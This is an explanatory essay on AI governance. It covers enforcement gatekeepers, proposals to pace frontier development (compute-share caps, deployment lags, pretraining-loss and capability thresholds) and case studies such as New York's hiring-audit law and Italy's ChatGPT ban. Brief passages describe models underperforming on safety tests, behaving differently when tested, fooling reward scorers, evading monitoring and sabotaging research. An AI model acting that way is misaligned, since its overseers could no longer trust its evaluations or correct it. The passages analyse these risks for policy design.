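Rules on use can be enforced without inspecting every user, because people who misuse AI often need another company's services, for example to collect payments, order materials or reach an audience. *Mapping AI Policy* describes the platforms that provide these services as the last major chokepoint before harm occurs.

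A developer can control access to its model until it publishes the weights, and Küspert and colleagues note that it can search its logs for patterns of misuse. After publication, a cloud platform that hosts the model can still close a customer's account, but it may not know what the customer is doing unless it reads the customer's data.

App stores can enforce a ban on a type of product. A nudification app has to advertise what it does to attract customers, so a store can find and remove it without watching anyone use it. But the seller can move to a website, and people with the right open-weight model don't need the app.

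Payment firms could then refuse to serve the website. American banks already have to verify their customers and report suspicious transactions under the Bank Secrecy Act, so they have staff and systems for this work. They can see who is paying whom, but not what the software produces. Refusing service would hurt a business that sells banned software more than a criminal who uses it alone or accepts cryptocurrency.

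Gatekeepers work best where they handle something narrow and dangerous, because screening a huge number of mostly innocent transactions produces too many false alarms. Suppose a platform handles a billion transactions a year, of which 1,000 would help somebody do serious harm. Its screening system catches 99 per cent of those and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 innocent transactions. It will flag 990 harmful transactions and about a million innocent ones, so only about one alert in 1,000 will be correct. Now suppose a supplier of dangerous biological materials receives 100,000 orders a year, ten of them from people planning harm. The same system would flag about ten harmful orders and 100 innocent ones, few enough for staff to check by hand.

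Platforms also can't easily tell whether a person or an AI agent is placing an order. The law professor Jonathan Zittrain has proposed that agents carry identification similar to a licence plate. This would help with agents whose owners are honest, but an owner planning a crime has a strong reason to omit the identification.

Insurers have a financial reason to inspect their customers, because insurers pay when something goes wrong. If the law required developers or hospitals to carry insurance, premiums would also show which systems insurers considered riskiest. The Price-Anderson Act, which governs compensation for nuclear accidents in the United States, is one possible template. But insurers still lack the data to price AI risks well, and people who use AI to commit fraud won't buy insurance.

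Some existing regulators can often apply current law to AI without waiting for legislators. In the US, for example, the Food and Drug Administration already assesses medical devices, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission handles discrimination in hiring. Howell (2026), in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, argues that managing risk in the industries that use AI matters as much as managing it at frontier developers, who can't manage it alone. The main weaknesses of relying on existing regulators are that some products fall between agencies' remits and that agencies can grow too close to the industries they oversee.

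### Many inspections or few?

Suppose a regulator has $20 million a year, and a thorough inspection costs $2 million at a frontier developer and $2,000 at an employer that uses AI in hiring. The regulator can inspect all ten developers, or 10,000 of a million employers. If it inspects the developers, it might find a model that can help people make weapons, but it won't find an employer whose settings reject older applicants. It can find that kind of discrimination by inspecting employers, but only at the 1% it visits.

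If an employer saves $5,000 a year by skipping the required checks, and has a 1 per cent chance of being caught, the fine must exceed $500,000 to make complying worthwhile. Many small employers could not pay that much. Heavy fines are also a poor substitute for frequent inspection, since research cited in *Mapping AI Policy* finds that the certainty of punishment deters people far more than its severity.

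Gatekeepers can improve these odds. If the companies that sell hiring software had to report customers who switched off the checks, and this exposed one offender in five, any fine above $25,000 would be enough. But a hacker running an open-weight model on a home computer has no supplier watching. Officials could have intervened before the developer published the weights. At that point they could have tested the model's capabilities, but they could not have known how this person would use it.

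## What should a limit on AI development measure?

Officials can visit ten frontier developers cheaply, but they need something to measure. In 2026 several researchers and company leaders called for pacing, which means deliberately delaying when developers build models of a given capability. Nobody can measure danger directly, so each proposal relies on a substitute, such as the computing power a company uses for research or its latest model's score on a test. Limiting the substitute gives companies a reason to keep the measurement within the limit without slowing development.

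In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) divides the proposals into input limits, safety gates and speed limits. An input limit reduces the resources that go into AI development. A safety gate halts development until the developer meets a standard, and a speed limit caps how much progress is allowed in a given time. Leicht recommends using all three in sequence. If nobody has worked out the details by the time politicians become alarmed, Leicht expects them to take blunt measures, such as shutting down one or two labs.

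### Training operations

California, New York and the EU use the number of operations used to train a model only to decide which developers have extra duties, but a government could also cap that number. It is a fair measure of how much computing a developer has bought, but a worse measure of what the model can do, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing.

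Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that this efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If an ability needs 10^26 operations today, then after t years it needs

10^26 / 6^t

This falls to 10^25 when 6^t = 10, which happens after 1.29 years, or about 15 months. The last column of the table uses the cluster of 100,000 H200 chips from the first section.

| Time from now | Operations for the same ability | Time on 100,000 H200 chips |
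|---|---|---|
| Today | 10^26 | 29 days |
| 1 year | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5 days |
| 15 months | About 10^25 | 3 days |
| 2 years | 2.8 × 10^24 | 19 hours |
| 3 years | 4.6 × 10^23 | 3 hours |

The sixfold figure is uncertain, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. The tenfold fall would take 25 months if efficiency improved only threefold a year, and 12 months if it improved tenfold.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. If that figure covers every stage of training, the duties that California and New York attach to individual models above 10^26 operations do not apply to most of those Claude models. Faisal (2026) points out in *Anthropic Publishes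 Claude's Loss Curve* that outsiders had assumed much higher numbers. Regulators therefore need the developer's own records.

A legislature could lower the threshold sixfold every year to keep up. After three years it would be about 5 × 10^23 operations, and it would cover many small companies that train less efficiently and so produce much weaker models.

A company can also technically meet an operation limit by shifting work to where it isn't counted. It might divide one large job among several models, train a model on a stronger model's outputs (distillation), or use more computation for inference so that a smaller model can work longer on each problem. California's rule that later training stages count towards the total covers only some of these methods.

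Capping the size of training runs has another drawback even if every company obeys. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) warns of a "software overhang", a store of better methods that researchers build up while they wait for permission to train. If a government froze the size of training runs for two years while methods improved sixfold a year, developers who saved up those methods could then train a model that would previously have taken 36 times as many operations. The progress would arrive all at once, whereas pacing is meant to spread it out. Thieves could also steal the unused methods during the freeze.

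An operation count is still an easy way to decide which developers to examine more closely, but a limit on operations would need constant revision if it were meant to cap what models can do.

### The share of compute spent on research

To avoid an overhang, a limit has to slow the research as well as the final training run. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes capping the share of a company's compute used for research that makes models more capable.

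Their proposal begins with disclosure. A company would log every job that runs on its chips, with the chip type, the chip-hours and who started it. The log would also point to the code and data for a research job, or to the model for an inference job. Because chips differ in computing power, the company would convert the hours into a common unit. AI systems and human reviewers would then classify each job, and the company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check.

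Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with two invented disclosures, one from a company that is not pacing and one from a company that is.

| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The capabilities figure includes a small amount of customer use that the company later trains on.

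They suggest a slightly tighter cap of 15 per cent. According to the blog version of the proposal, a cap that began in January 2027 would add roughly a year before an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems improve each other very rapidly. They think a year is probably too short to prevent a disaster, and would use it to set up a more lasting regime. They say they are not very confident in any single detail.

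A simple formula shows why such a deep cut would have a moderate effect. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour here includes work by AI as well as by people. A company that went from 66 to 15 per cent would keep 23 per cent of its research compute. Since 0.23^0.45 is about 0.51, progress would continue at about half its former speed, and an explosion that would have taken one year would take two. The real slowdown could be greater, because the AI agents that supply part of the labour run on the same capped chips.

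The cap would also weaken as companies bought more chips, because it limits a share of their compute rather than a fixed amount. Once a company's total compute had grown to 4.4 times its original level, 15 per cent of it would equal 66 per cent of the original total. A company that doubled its compute every year would reach that point in a little over two years. Regulators could prevent this by lowering the percentage or capping chip-hours instead.

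A dispute about Anthropic provides evidence on how much research compute matters. METR estimated that Anthropic's research had sped up and that AI accounted for 80 per cent of the acceleration. Tadepalli objects that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy them more compute for experiments. Allowing for that lowers AI's share to under half. If Tadepalli is right, a limit on research compute acts on one of the main causes of the acceleration. The size of the effect depends on the exponents in the formula, which nobody has measured precisely.

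Where the freed compute goes also matters. In the invented disclosures, the company takes 46 percentage points from capabilities research and gives 32 to customers and only seven to other research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers. In the model, moving compute from customers to safety research leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged, while moving it from capabilities research delays them, which gives safety researchers more time but postpones better services.

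In Gan's baseline, a lab that moves compute from customers to safety research early cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent. If the starting probability is 25 per cent, it falls to 14. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research does less than one percentage point better. The starting probabilities are assumptions, and the result depends on whether safety research can use compute to lower risk. If it can, a cap that mostly moves compute to customers is a less efficient way to reduce risk than moving compute to safety research.

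### What counts as capabilities research?

A company could comply with the cap by relabelling its research. Dean and Larsen would count any job that improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. They accept that no precise definition exists, but argue that the exact line matters little as long as companies can't get large capability gains from permitted work.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, point out that the simplest definition would count everything an AI company does. That definition would be hard to evade, but it would leave no room for safety research or serving the public. They therefore allow exceptions, but would rather count harmless work as capabilities research by mistake than miss work that speeds up progress. Small jobs hardly matter in their scheme because they use so little compute.

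Their preference makes evasion harder but discourages some useful research. Suppose a team is developing a way to make models follow instructions more reliably. Customers would be safer, but the models would also become more useful for building other models. If the whole project counts against a 15 per cent cap, the company may drop it for one that improves only capabilities, since both use up the same allowance.

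An earlier proposal, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), avoids judging what research is for. It suggests that companies use at least 70 per cent of their compute to serve customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research whose code and results they publish, with limited exceptions. That would leave at most 5 per cent for everything else. A company could try to pass off capabilities research as safety research, but it would have to give the results to its competitors. Publication could also spread dangerous methods, so the exceptions would need to be chosen carefully.

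Auditors face problems besides definitions. Dean and Larsen mention companies using someone else's compute, executives deceiving the auditor, and employees hiding work from executives. They say their basic method is too weak to verify a slowdown when people try to evade it in these ways, but that additional measures could reduce the error to about 6 per cent. If this means 6 per cent of all the company's compute, a company that reports using 15 per cent might be using 21 per cent, two fifths more than the cap allows.

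Random checks would help against persistent cheating. Each disclosure would describe, say, 30 projects outside capabilities research, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they use. If 10 per cent of that compute were mislabelled, the chance that the 30 included at least one mislabelled project would be 1 − 0.9^30, or 96 per cent. If only 2 per cent were mislabelled, the chance would be 45 per cent in one disclosure but 97 per cent over six, which would take about three months. The auditor would still have to recognise that a project was mislabelled, and the sample can't include jobs that were never logged.

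### Making researchers use older models

Another input to limit is the help that AI companies' researchers get from their own models. Under a deployment lag, a company could use a new model for AI research only after a waiting period. Lifland and colleagues suggest perhaps nine months from the end of training. A company that finished a better model every three months would then do its research with a model about three generations old. Under a freeze, a company could not use any model above a fixed level of ability for AI research, however long ago the model's training ended.

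A lag also delays the point at which a model capable of sabotaging research could do so. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a shorter wait, which Faisal describes as a set number of days after training for internal models that advance the frontier. In late November, Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by six weeks, citing concerns about self-improvement. However, that training delay does not restrict what its existing models may do.

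A lag slows progress more when models are improving faster. Suppose better models double the amount of research labour every nine months. A nine-month lag then halves the labour available at any given time, and since 0.5^0.55 is 0.68, the formula above implies that progress slows by about a third. If better models quadruple the labour in nine months, the same lag slows progress by more than half. A lag therefore has little effect while AI contributes little to research, and a larger effect when a runaway acceleration begins.

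The cap on research compute has the opposite pattern. It takes full effect at once and weakens as the company buys chips. This supports the judgement in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* by elifland and romeo (2026) that caps are similar to lags or slightly better, but that combining them is best. The post adds that if one proves much easier to adopt, reformers should push for that one.

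A company could evade a lag by buying help from a competitor whose newer model is already on sale, or by having a separate firm do the research and hand over the results. It could also argue that an improved version of an old model is still the old model. So elifland and romeo define the lag partly by capability, allowing any model no more capable than those the company trained before the cut-off date. Applying this rule requires measuring what models can do as well as checking when they were trained.

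Lifland argues that lags also need full records of compute. An auditor must be able to tell research from serving customers and confirm that no restricted model is running on chips outside the records. A lag is therefore not much easier to enforce than a cap, although it avoids having to convert different chips into a common unit.

### Tests that trigger duties

A safety gate can leave a company's research spending unrestricted and halt development only when a model shows a dangerous ability. Some developers have already adopted voluntary versions. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, their frameworks specify in advance which abilities would pose an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards, such as enabling people with basic technical training to make and use biological or chemical weapons. The developer then tests the model for these abilities,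 and the results influence whether it continues building the model or releases it.

In one kind of test, novices attempt a simulation of the main steps in a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without, and the testers compare how many succeed. This measures something much closer to harm than a count of operations does, but it is slow and imprecise. Suppose 5 of 50 novices succeed without the model and 15 of 50 succeed with it. The model seems to raise the success rate by 20 percentage points, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 5 to 35 points. If the limit were set at 10 points, a model could pass or fail by chance.

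Automated tests are cheaper, but many have become too easy. If a model answers every question correctly, the test shows only a lower limit on its ability. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* argues that this undermines company safety frameworks, because developers justify releasing a model partly by showing an upper limit on its risk. It suggests testing models on unsolved problems. METR's capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), similarly concludes that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

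A developer also benefits from a low score when a high one would stop its work. It can choose weak tests, give the model poor tools or too little time, or train it to do badly on the kinds of questions regulators ask. Even an honest developer can get a wrong score, because a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Outside testers with full access and secret questions could reduce these problems, but they could not foresee every later use.

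Setting the trigger well below the level of real danger allows for such mistakes, but setting it too low also halts harmless models. The gate, like a release condition, comes too late to prevent an accident during training, but it can stop the next, larger run.

The standard a developer must meet before resuming development is at least as hard to define. A rule might require the developer to secure its weights against a particular kind of thief, and an inspector can check whether it has. A requirement to show that the model will not deceive its supervisors is much harder to check, and developers could meet it with paperwork that nobody knows how to disprove.

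### Pretraining loss

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested setting a threshold that doesn't depend on testing particular abilities. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues for comparing models by their pretraining loss, which measures how badly they predict text.

Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict its training data one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. To calculate the loss, researchers give the model a passage it did not see in training and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the rest of the calculation, which takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results:

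loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

If a model gave one correct token a probability of 80 per cent and the next 20 per cent, the two terms would be 0.22 and 1.61, and the loss would be their average, 0.92. A lower loss means better prediction. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50 per cent would have a loss of 0.69.

Pachocki believes that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, and expects more of them when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's scale. Under the proposal, developers would agree on "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross them until their methods of understanding and monitoring AI reached a concrete milestone. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes one example, a successor to the current monitoring of models' written reasoning. Further limits would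 follow, so the scheme could develop from a single stopping point into something like a speed limit on AI development.

The timing would be tight. OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. Crossing Pachocki's window from 0.70 to 0.68 would have taken 11 months at the old rate and would take about seven weeks at the new one. The exact rates may change with more data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the sample is small and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the acceleration comes from how OpenAI measured the loss, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

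Kaplan replied for Anthropic within two weeks. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but raised three objections to basing a limit on loss.

First, it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. Faisal reports the figures Kaplan used. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the index described in Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many tests into one scale.

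| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Anthropic calculated the scores itself, and Radar Digital warns that the test settings varied, but OpenAI's data also support the objection. Mowshowitz observes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came after pretraining.

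Kaplan's second objection is that a company could make its model's measured loss worse without making the model weaker. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, Kaplan thinks changes to the training method could do this at almost no cost. Davidmanheim considers loss harder to manipulate than most plausible alternatives, but agrees that a company could easily spoil its result on a known sample of text on purpose. Auditors could prevent the crudest version of this by testing the model on a secret sample.

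The third is that a limit on pretraining alone would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that pursue the wrong aims. A model rewarded for a high score may learn to fool the scorer. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for this stage, and 凤凰网 reports that it has evidence linking faulty ones to some recent incidents. If Kaplan is right, a loss limit could leave companies with models that are equally capable but less safe.

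Companies also divide text into tokens differently, which makes their models' average losses hard to compare. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 90. If one developer splits the passage into 100 tokens, its average is 0.90. If the other splits it into 130 shorter tokens, its average is 0.69, which would put an equally good model inside Pachocki's window. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a careless rule would favour OpenAI. Staff at OpenAI replied that they had not proposed a specific rule and that adjusting for the difference was easy. The adjustment is easy if everyone uses the same text and divides the total loss by its number of characters.

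Pachocki also mentioned "other measurements," so Kaplan's objections apply mainly to a limit on loss alone. A sharp fall in loss would still be a useful warning that a stronger model may be coming, since it would appear before training is finished, but a high loss is weak evidence of safety.

### Speed limits on ability and risk

A speed limit would cap how fast AI capabilities improve. Companies might agree, for example, that their best models should gain no more than ten points a year on a capability index. OpenAI gained 22 points between GPT-4o and o3, released about 11 months apart, so such a rule would have delayed o3 by more than a year. The rule would have applied whether the gain came from pretraining, reinforcement learning or better use of inference.

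A company subject to this limit would have the same reasons to score badly as one facing a safety gate. A combined index also hides differences between abilities. A model could get much better at biology and slightly worse at everything else without changing its overall score. Regulators would have to keep some of the tests private and replace tests as models mastered them, which would make it hard to keep scores comparable from year to year.

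Different measures can also show different rates of progress. METR's central estimate is that OpenAI's loss has recently fallen seven times faster than before, with a range from four to ten. But Radar Digital reports that capability measures have not accelerated as much, and researchers have not settled why. A speed limit based on loss might therefore require an emergency stop while one based on capability allowed development to continue as usual.

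Lifland and colleagues would use a capability index to adjust an input limit. If the index rose too quickly, the government would raise the minimum shares of compute that companies must devote to serving customers and to published safety research. This approach tolerates some error in both measures, because the shares don't have to predict progress exactly and the index doesn't have to trigger an immediate halt. But the government would react late if a company's AI capabilities leapt between measurements.

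Kaplan proposes tracking three things in addition to loss: the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last is the most direct measure of the acceleration that many advocates of pacing fear, but it has to be estimated because nobody can observe how fast a company would have progressed without AI. The estimate depends heavily on the method, as shown by the disagreement over whether AI caused 80 per cent or less than half of Anthropic's acceleration.

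The most ambitious option is to limit risk itself. Lifland and colleagues imagine independent assessors enforcing a ceiling of, for example, 1 per cent existential risk a month. A company could proceed quickly if it had good evidence of safety, and would have a reason to choose a safer method even if that method used ten times as much compute. But this ceiling would allow a cumulative risk of 11 per cent over a year and 30 per cent over three years. No assessor could verify such small monthly probabilities from experience, and the estimates of assessors who depended on AI companies for work might tend to fall just below the ceiling. Lifland and colleagues consider this system ideal if governments run it well, but admit that its reliance on judgement makes it more vulnerable to incompetence and abuse.

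All these rules apply only to work auditors know about. A company could report a modest index score while running a stronger model on undeclared chips. Lifland therefore wants verified records of compute even where the limit concerns safeguards or ability. Kaplan wants outside auditors to work inside the labs, where they could test models the public never sees.

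## How well do rules on use work in practice?

Auditors who enforce a limit on AI development need records from about ten companies, whereas officials who enforce a rule on use have to find out what employers, programmers and criminals do with finished models. A few governments have tried to do this since 2023. Firms and individuals have escaped these rules in different ways. Officials who discover that a firm has ignored a rule can act on it, because the firm has a known address and money to pay a fine. Discovering that an individual has got round a rule may achieve little, since that person is often anonymous or abroad.

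### New York's law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial AI. An employer that uses software to screen applicants or choose whom to promote must have an independent auditor check the software every year for bias by race and sex. The employer must post the results on its website and tell applicants about the software. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for a violation that lasts a year.

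*Null Compliance* (2024) reports what employers did in the first few months. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, most of which hire Cornell University graduates, and spent up to 30 minutes on each as a job seeker might. The researchers checked the results and asked the employers what the students had missed. Only 18 employers had posted an audit, and only 13 had posted a notice to applicants. Of the 267 employers with openings in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

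These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law. The law applies only if the software replaces human judgement or "substantially assists" it. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the software's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Each employer decides for itself whether it meets this test. An employer that gives the score more weight than any other factor has to pay for an audit, but another employer using the same software might not have to. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

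An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has no such software, considers itself exempt or is hiding a bad result. The researchers call this "null compliance". If the law covered one in ten of the 267 employers, the compliance rate was about 52 per cent, but it was only 9 per cent if the law covered six in ten.

The audits that employers did post showed suspiciously little sign of bias. They report impact ratios, which divide the software's selection rate for one group by its rate for the most-selected group. If it selects 50 per cent of men and 35 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in American discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible bias. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the audits were below 0.8. But auditors told researchers in a companion study that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8,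 and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

Local Law 144 doesn't forbid a low ratio, but an employer that posts one gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it under federal discrimination law. Losing such a case can cost far more than the city's fine, so an employer with a bad result has a good reason not to post it. One employer avoided the problem by not using its hiring software for jobs in New York. Whether applicants benefited depends on how biased its human recruiters are, and no law requires the employer to report that.

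New York City enforced its AI hiring law mostly by waiting for complaints, though applicants rarely know enough about an employer's software to make one. The State Comptroller, New York State's chief auditor, examined the city's enforcement up to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials found one problem in 32 companies' posted audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Three quarters of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the right department.

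These figures suggest that employers had little reason to fear a fine. Suppose that one violation in ten leads someone to phone the city, a quarter of the calls reach the department, and officials recognise one violation in 17. The chance of a fine is then about 0.15 per cent (0.1 × 0.25 × 1/17), so even the maximum fine for a full year has an expected cost of only about $800. If every call reached the department and officials recognised every violation, the same fine would have an expected cost of about $55,000.

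The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints. These changes would still let employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. The city could instead require every large employer to declare whether it uses hiring software and how much weight it gives the scores. Failing to declare would then be a violation, and a false declaration would be riskier than saying nothing is now.

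### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the start of April 2023, citing privacy concerns, and lifted the ban about four weeks later. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compares more than 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. On the first two working days of the ban, Italians who listed an employer or other organisation were about half as likely as expected to release new software, but the difference disappeared after that.

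The finding was not robust. Broader measures of the same programmers' output showed no significant change, and neither did any measure for programmers who listed no organisation. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) replaced the paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, a study of more than 36,000 users, and found no significant effect on output overall. Less experienced programmers were about 10 per cent more likely to produce something on the first two working days of the ban, perhaps because they no longer had to fix the chatbot's mistakes. More experienced ones resolved slightly fewer of the problems users had reported. The ban therefore seems to have done little harm to Italian programmers' output, at least in the first week.

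Both versions found that Italians looked for ways around the ban. Many searched for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country. On the first working day, Google's index of these searches, which runs from 0 to 100, was 52 points higher than predicted from the trend in other EU countries. Over the week, Italians also used hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals where its users are, roughly a tenth more than predicted.

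Neither figure measures how many people kept using ChatGPT. Some people may have searched for a VPN without using one, and people use Tor for many other purposes. Italian programmers also had less need to evade the ban because they could still lawfully use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that runs on OpenAI's technology.

Later evidence comes closer to measuring use. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, trained software to detect wording typical of ChatGPT, such as frequent use of "delve", in the abstracts of scientific papers. By August 2023, about 12.6 per cent of new papers on three websites where scientists post early drafts showed signs of ChatGPT use. The share was higher in countries where OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT, such as China and Russia, than elsewhere. This gap appeared before the first major Chinese alternative opened to the general public.

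This doesn't mean that prohibition increases use. Scientists who write in a second language have more to gain from ChatGPT, and over 80 per cent of the papers from restricted countries came from China. To allow for this, Bao and colleagues compared only Asian countries where English isn't an official language, and use was still higher in the restricted ones. Demand may have differed in other ways, so the study can't show how much use the restrictions prevented. But they failed to keep ChatGPT from people with a strong reason to want it and the skill to get it, though they may have worked better on casual users.

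Italy's ban on ChatGPT worked better as pressure on OpenAI than as a barrier to individuals, who could easily evade it. OpenAI responded to the data protection authority's concerns within a month because it could not serve Italy openly until it did.

### Detecting malicious users

Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts that automated safeguards and human investigators had identified as breaking its rules on hacking. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes notable cases from December 2025 to August 2026. The offenders included suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals and spyware sellers, and their activities included fraud, surveillance, hacking and weapons development.

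Police would probably have struggled to find many of these people without the company's records. But the number of bans has the same weakness as the number of audits in New York, because nobody knows how many offenders Anthropic missed. Anthropic disrupted the activity in every case it describes, but it chose to write only about cases it had disrupted.

Detection can also come too late. One group took more than a terabyte of data from a technology company. In another intrusion, the attackers went from one stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours, so banning them the next day would not have kept them out. A banned user can also open another account or use someone else's. One attacker used a stolen access key for about three weeks.

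Apart from one case of illicit distillation, none of the cases involved Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic says the models' safeguards greatly reduce their ability to do harmful hacking. The safeguards may explain why there were so few cases, but limits on who could use Mythos may also have helped, and some misuse may have gone undetected.

This monitoring is impossible when someone runs an open-weight model privately, because the developer has no requests to read and no account to close. The person can also remove any safeguards that came with the model. Open-weight models lag behind the leading models in hacking by four to seven months, so monitoring can cover everyone with a given level of hacking ability for only about that long.

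Monitoring is still useful when offenders can run their own models, because many prefer the best or most convenient model. The suspected Russian spies in Anthropic's report could presumably have run their own model, but they used Claude, where the company could detect them.

### Laws and platforms against nudification

Rules on use should work well against nudification tools, because few people defend the tools and their sellers advertise what they do. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the owners of 16 of the most visited nudification websites. The sites had received more than 200 million visits in the first half of that year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney's lawsuit* (2024).

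The San Francisco City Attorney announced in *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025) that ten sites were offline or unavailable in California by June 2025. Some companies that register web addresses had helped. One defendant, Briver LLC, agreed to pay $100,000 and accept a permanent ban on running such sites.

Progress then slowed, and by February 2026 the number of closed sites had risen only to 11, according to Indicator's *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*. The city had settled with two defendants, expected to win by default against at least three others, and was still trying to deliver the legal papers to another.

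Users had many other sites to choose from. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* reports that ten of the top sites received more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4 per cent more than six months earlier. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) counts 181 websites that offer such tools, some for as little as $1 an image. On 1 April 2026, 163 of them appeared to be accessible from Britain, and only two of those checked that users were adults.

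American federal law has had no clearer effect. In 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to post sexual images of people without their consent, including deepfakes, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's request. MrDeepfakes, a website for fake pornography, closed within days, though CBS News found no clear link. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) compares activity on related sites with an estimate of what would have happened without these two events, and concludes that activity held up. The events came too close together for the study to separate their effects. The study also starts from the day the House of Representatives passed the bill, so it provides little evidence of how the law works once prosecutors and platforms apply it.

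Platforms have a mixed record of enforcing rules on use. Meta promised in June 2025 to crack down on advertisements for nudification tools, but ran more than 25,000 of them that year. Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* found at least 4,431 that had appeared since 4 December.

The app stores did better. In March 2026, researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue easily found nudification apps in both Apple's and Google's stores. By June the same searches no longer turned them up, which suggests both companies had acted. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that Civitai, a website for sharing AI models, banned models designed to imitate real people, citing pressure from payment companies and new laws. These measures made the tools harder to find or build, but people could still go directly to nudification websites.

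*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most visited nudifier sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the morning the ban took effect. One morning is too short a test of the ban, but the investigation also found a longer-lasting problem. The EU allows nudified images if the person depicted has explicitly consented, and the sites mostly just ask users to confirm that they have consent.

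Reporters tested ten sites with an AI-generated picture, to avoid undressing a real person. None rejected the picture because of its content, and six produced a nude for free. But the test can't show what a site would do with a photograph of someone who hadn't consented. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators need either full access to how the sites process images or legal protection for tests with photographs people donate for the purpose. At least two sites sent the pictures to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba can't cut off these sites' access to the model if the label is right and the sites run it themselves.

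### When does a rule on use work?

Rules on use have worked best when officials can identify the user, the user has something to lose, outsiders can see what the user does, and a regulator is ready to respond. A company that controls access, such as an app store, can sometimes take the regulator's place.

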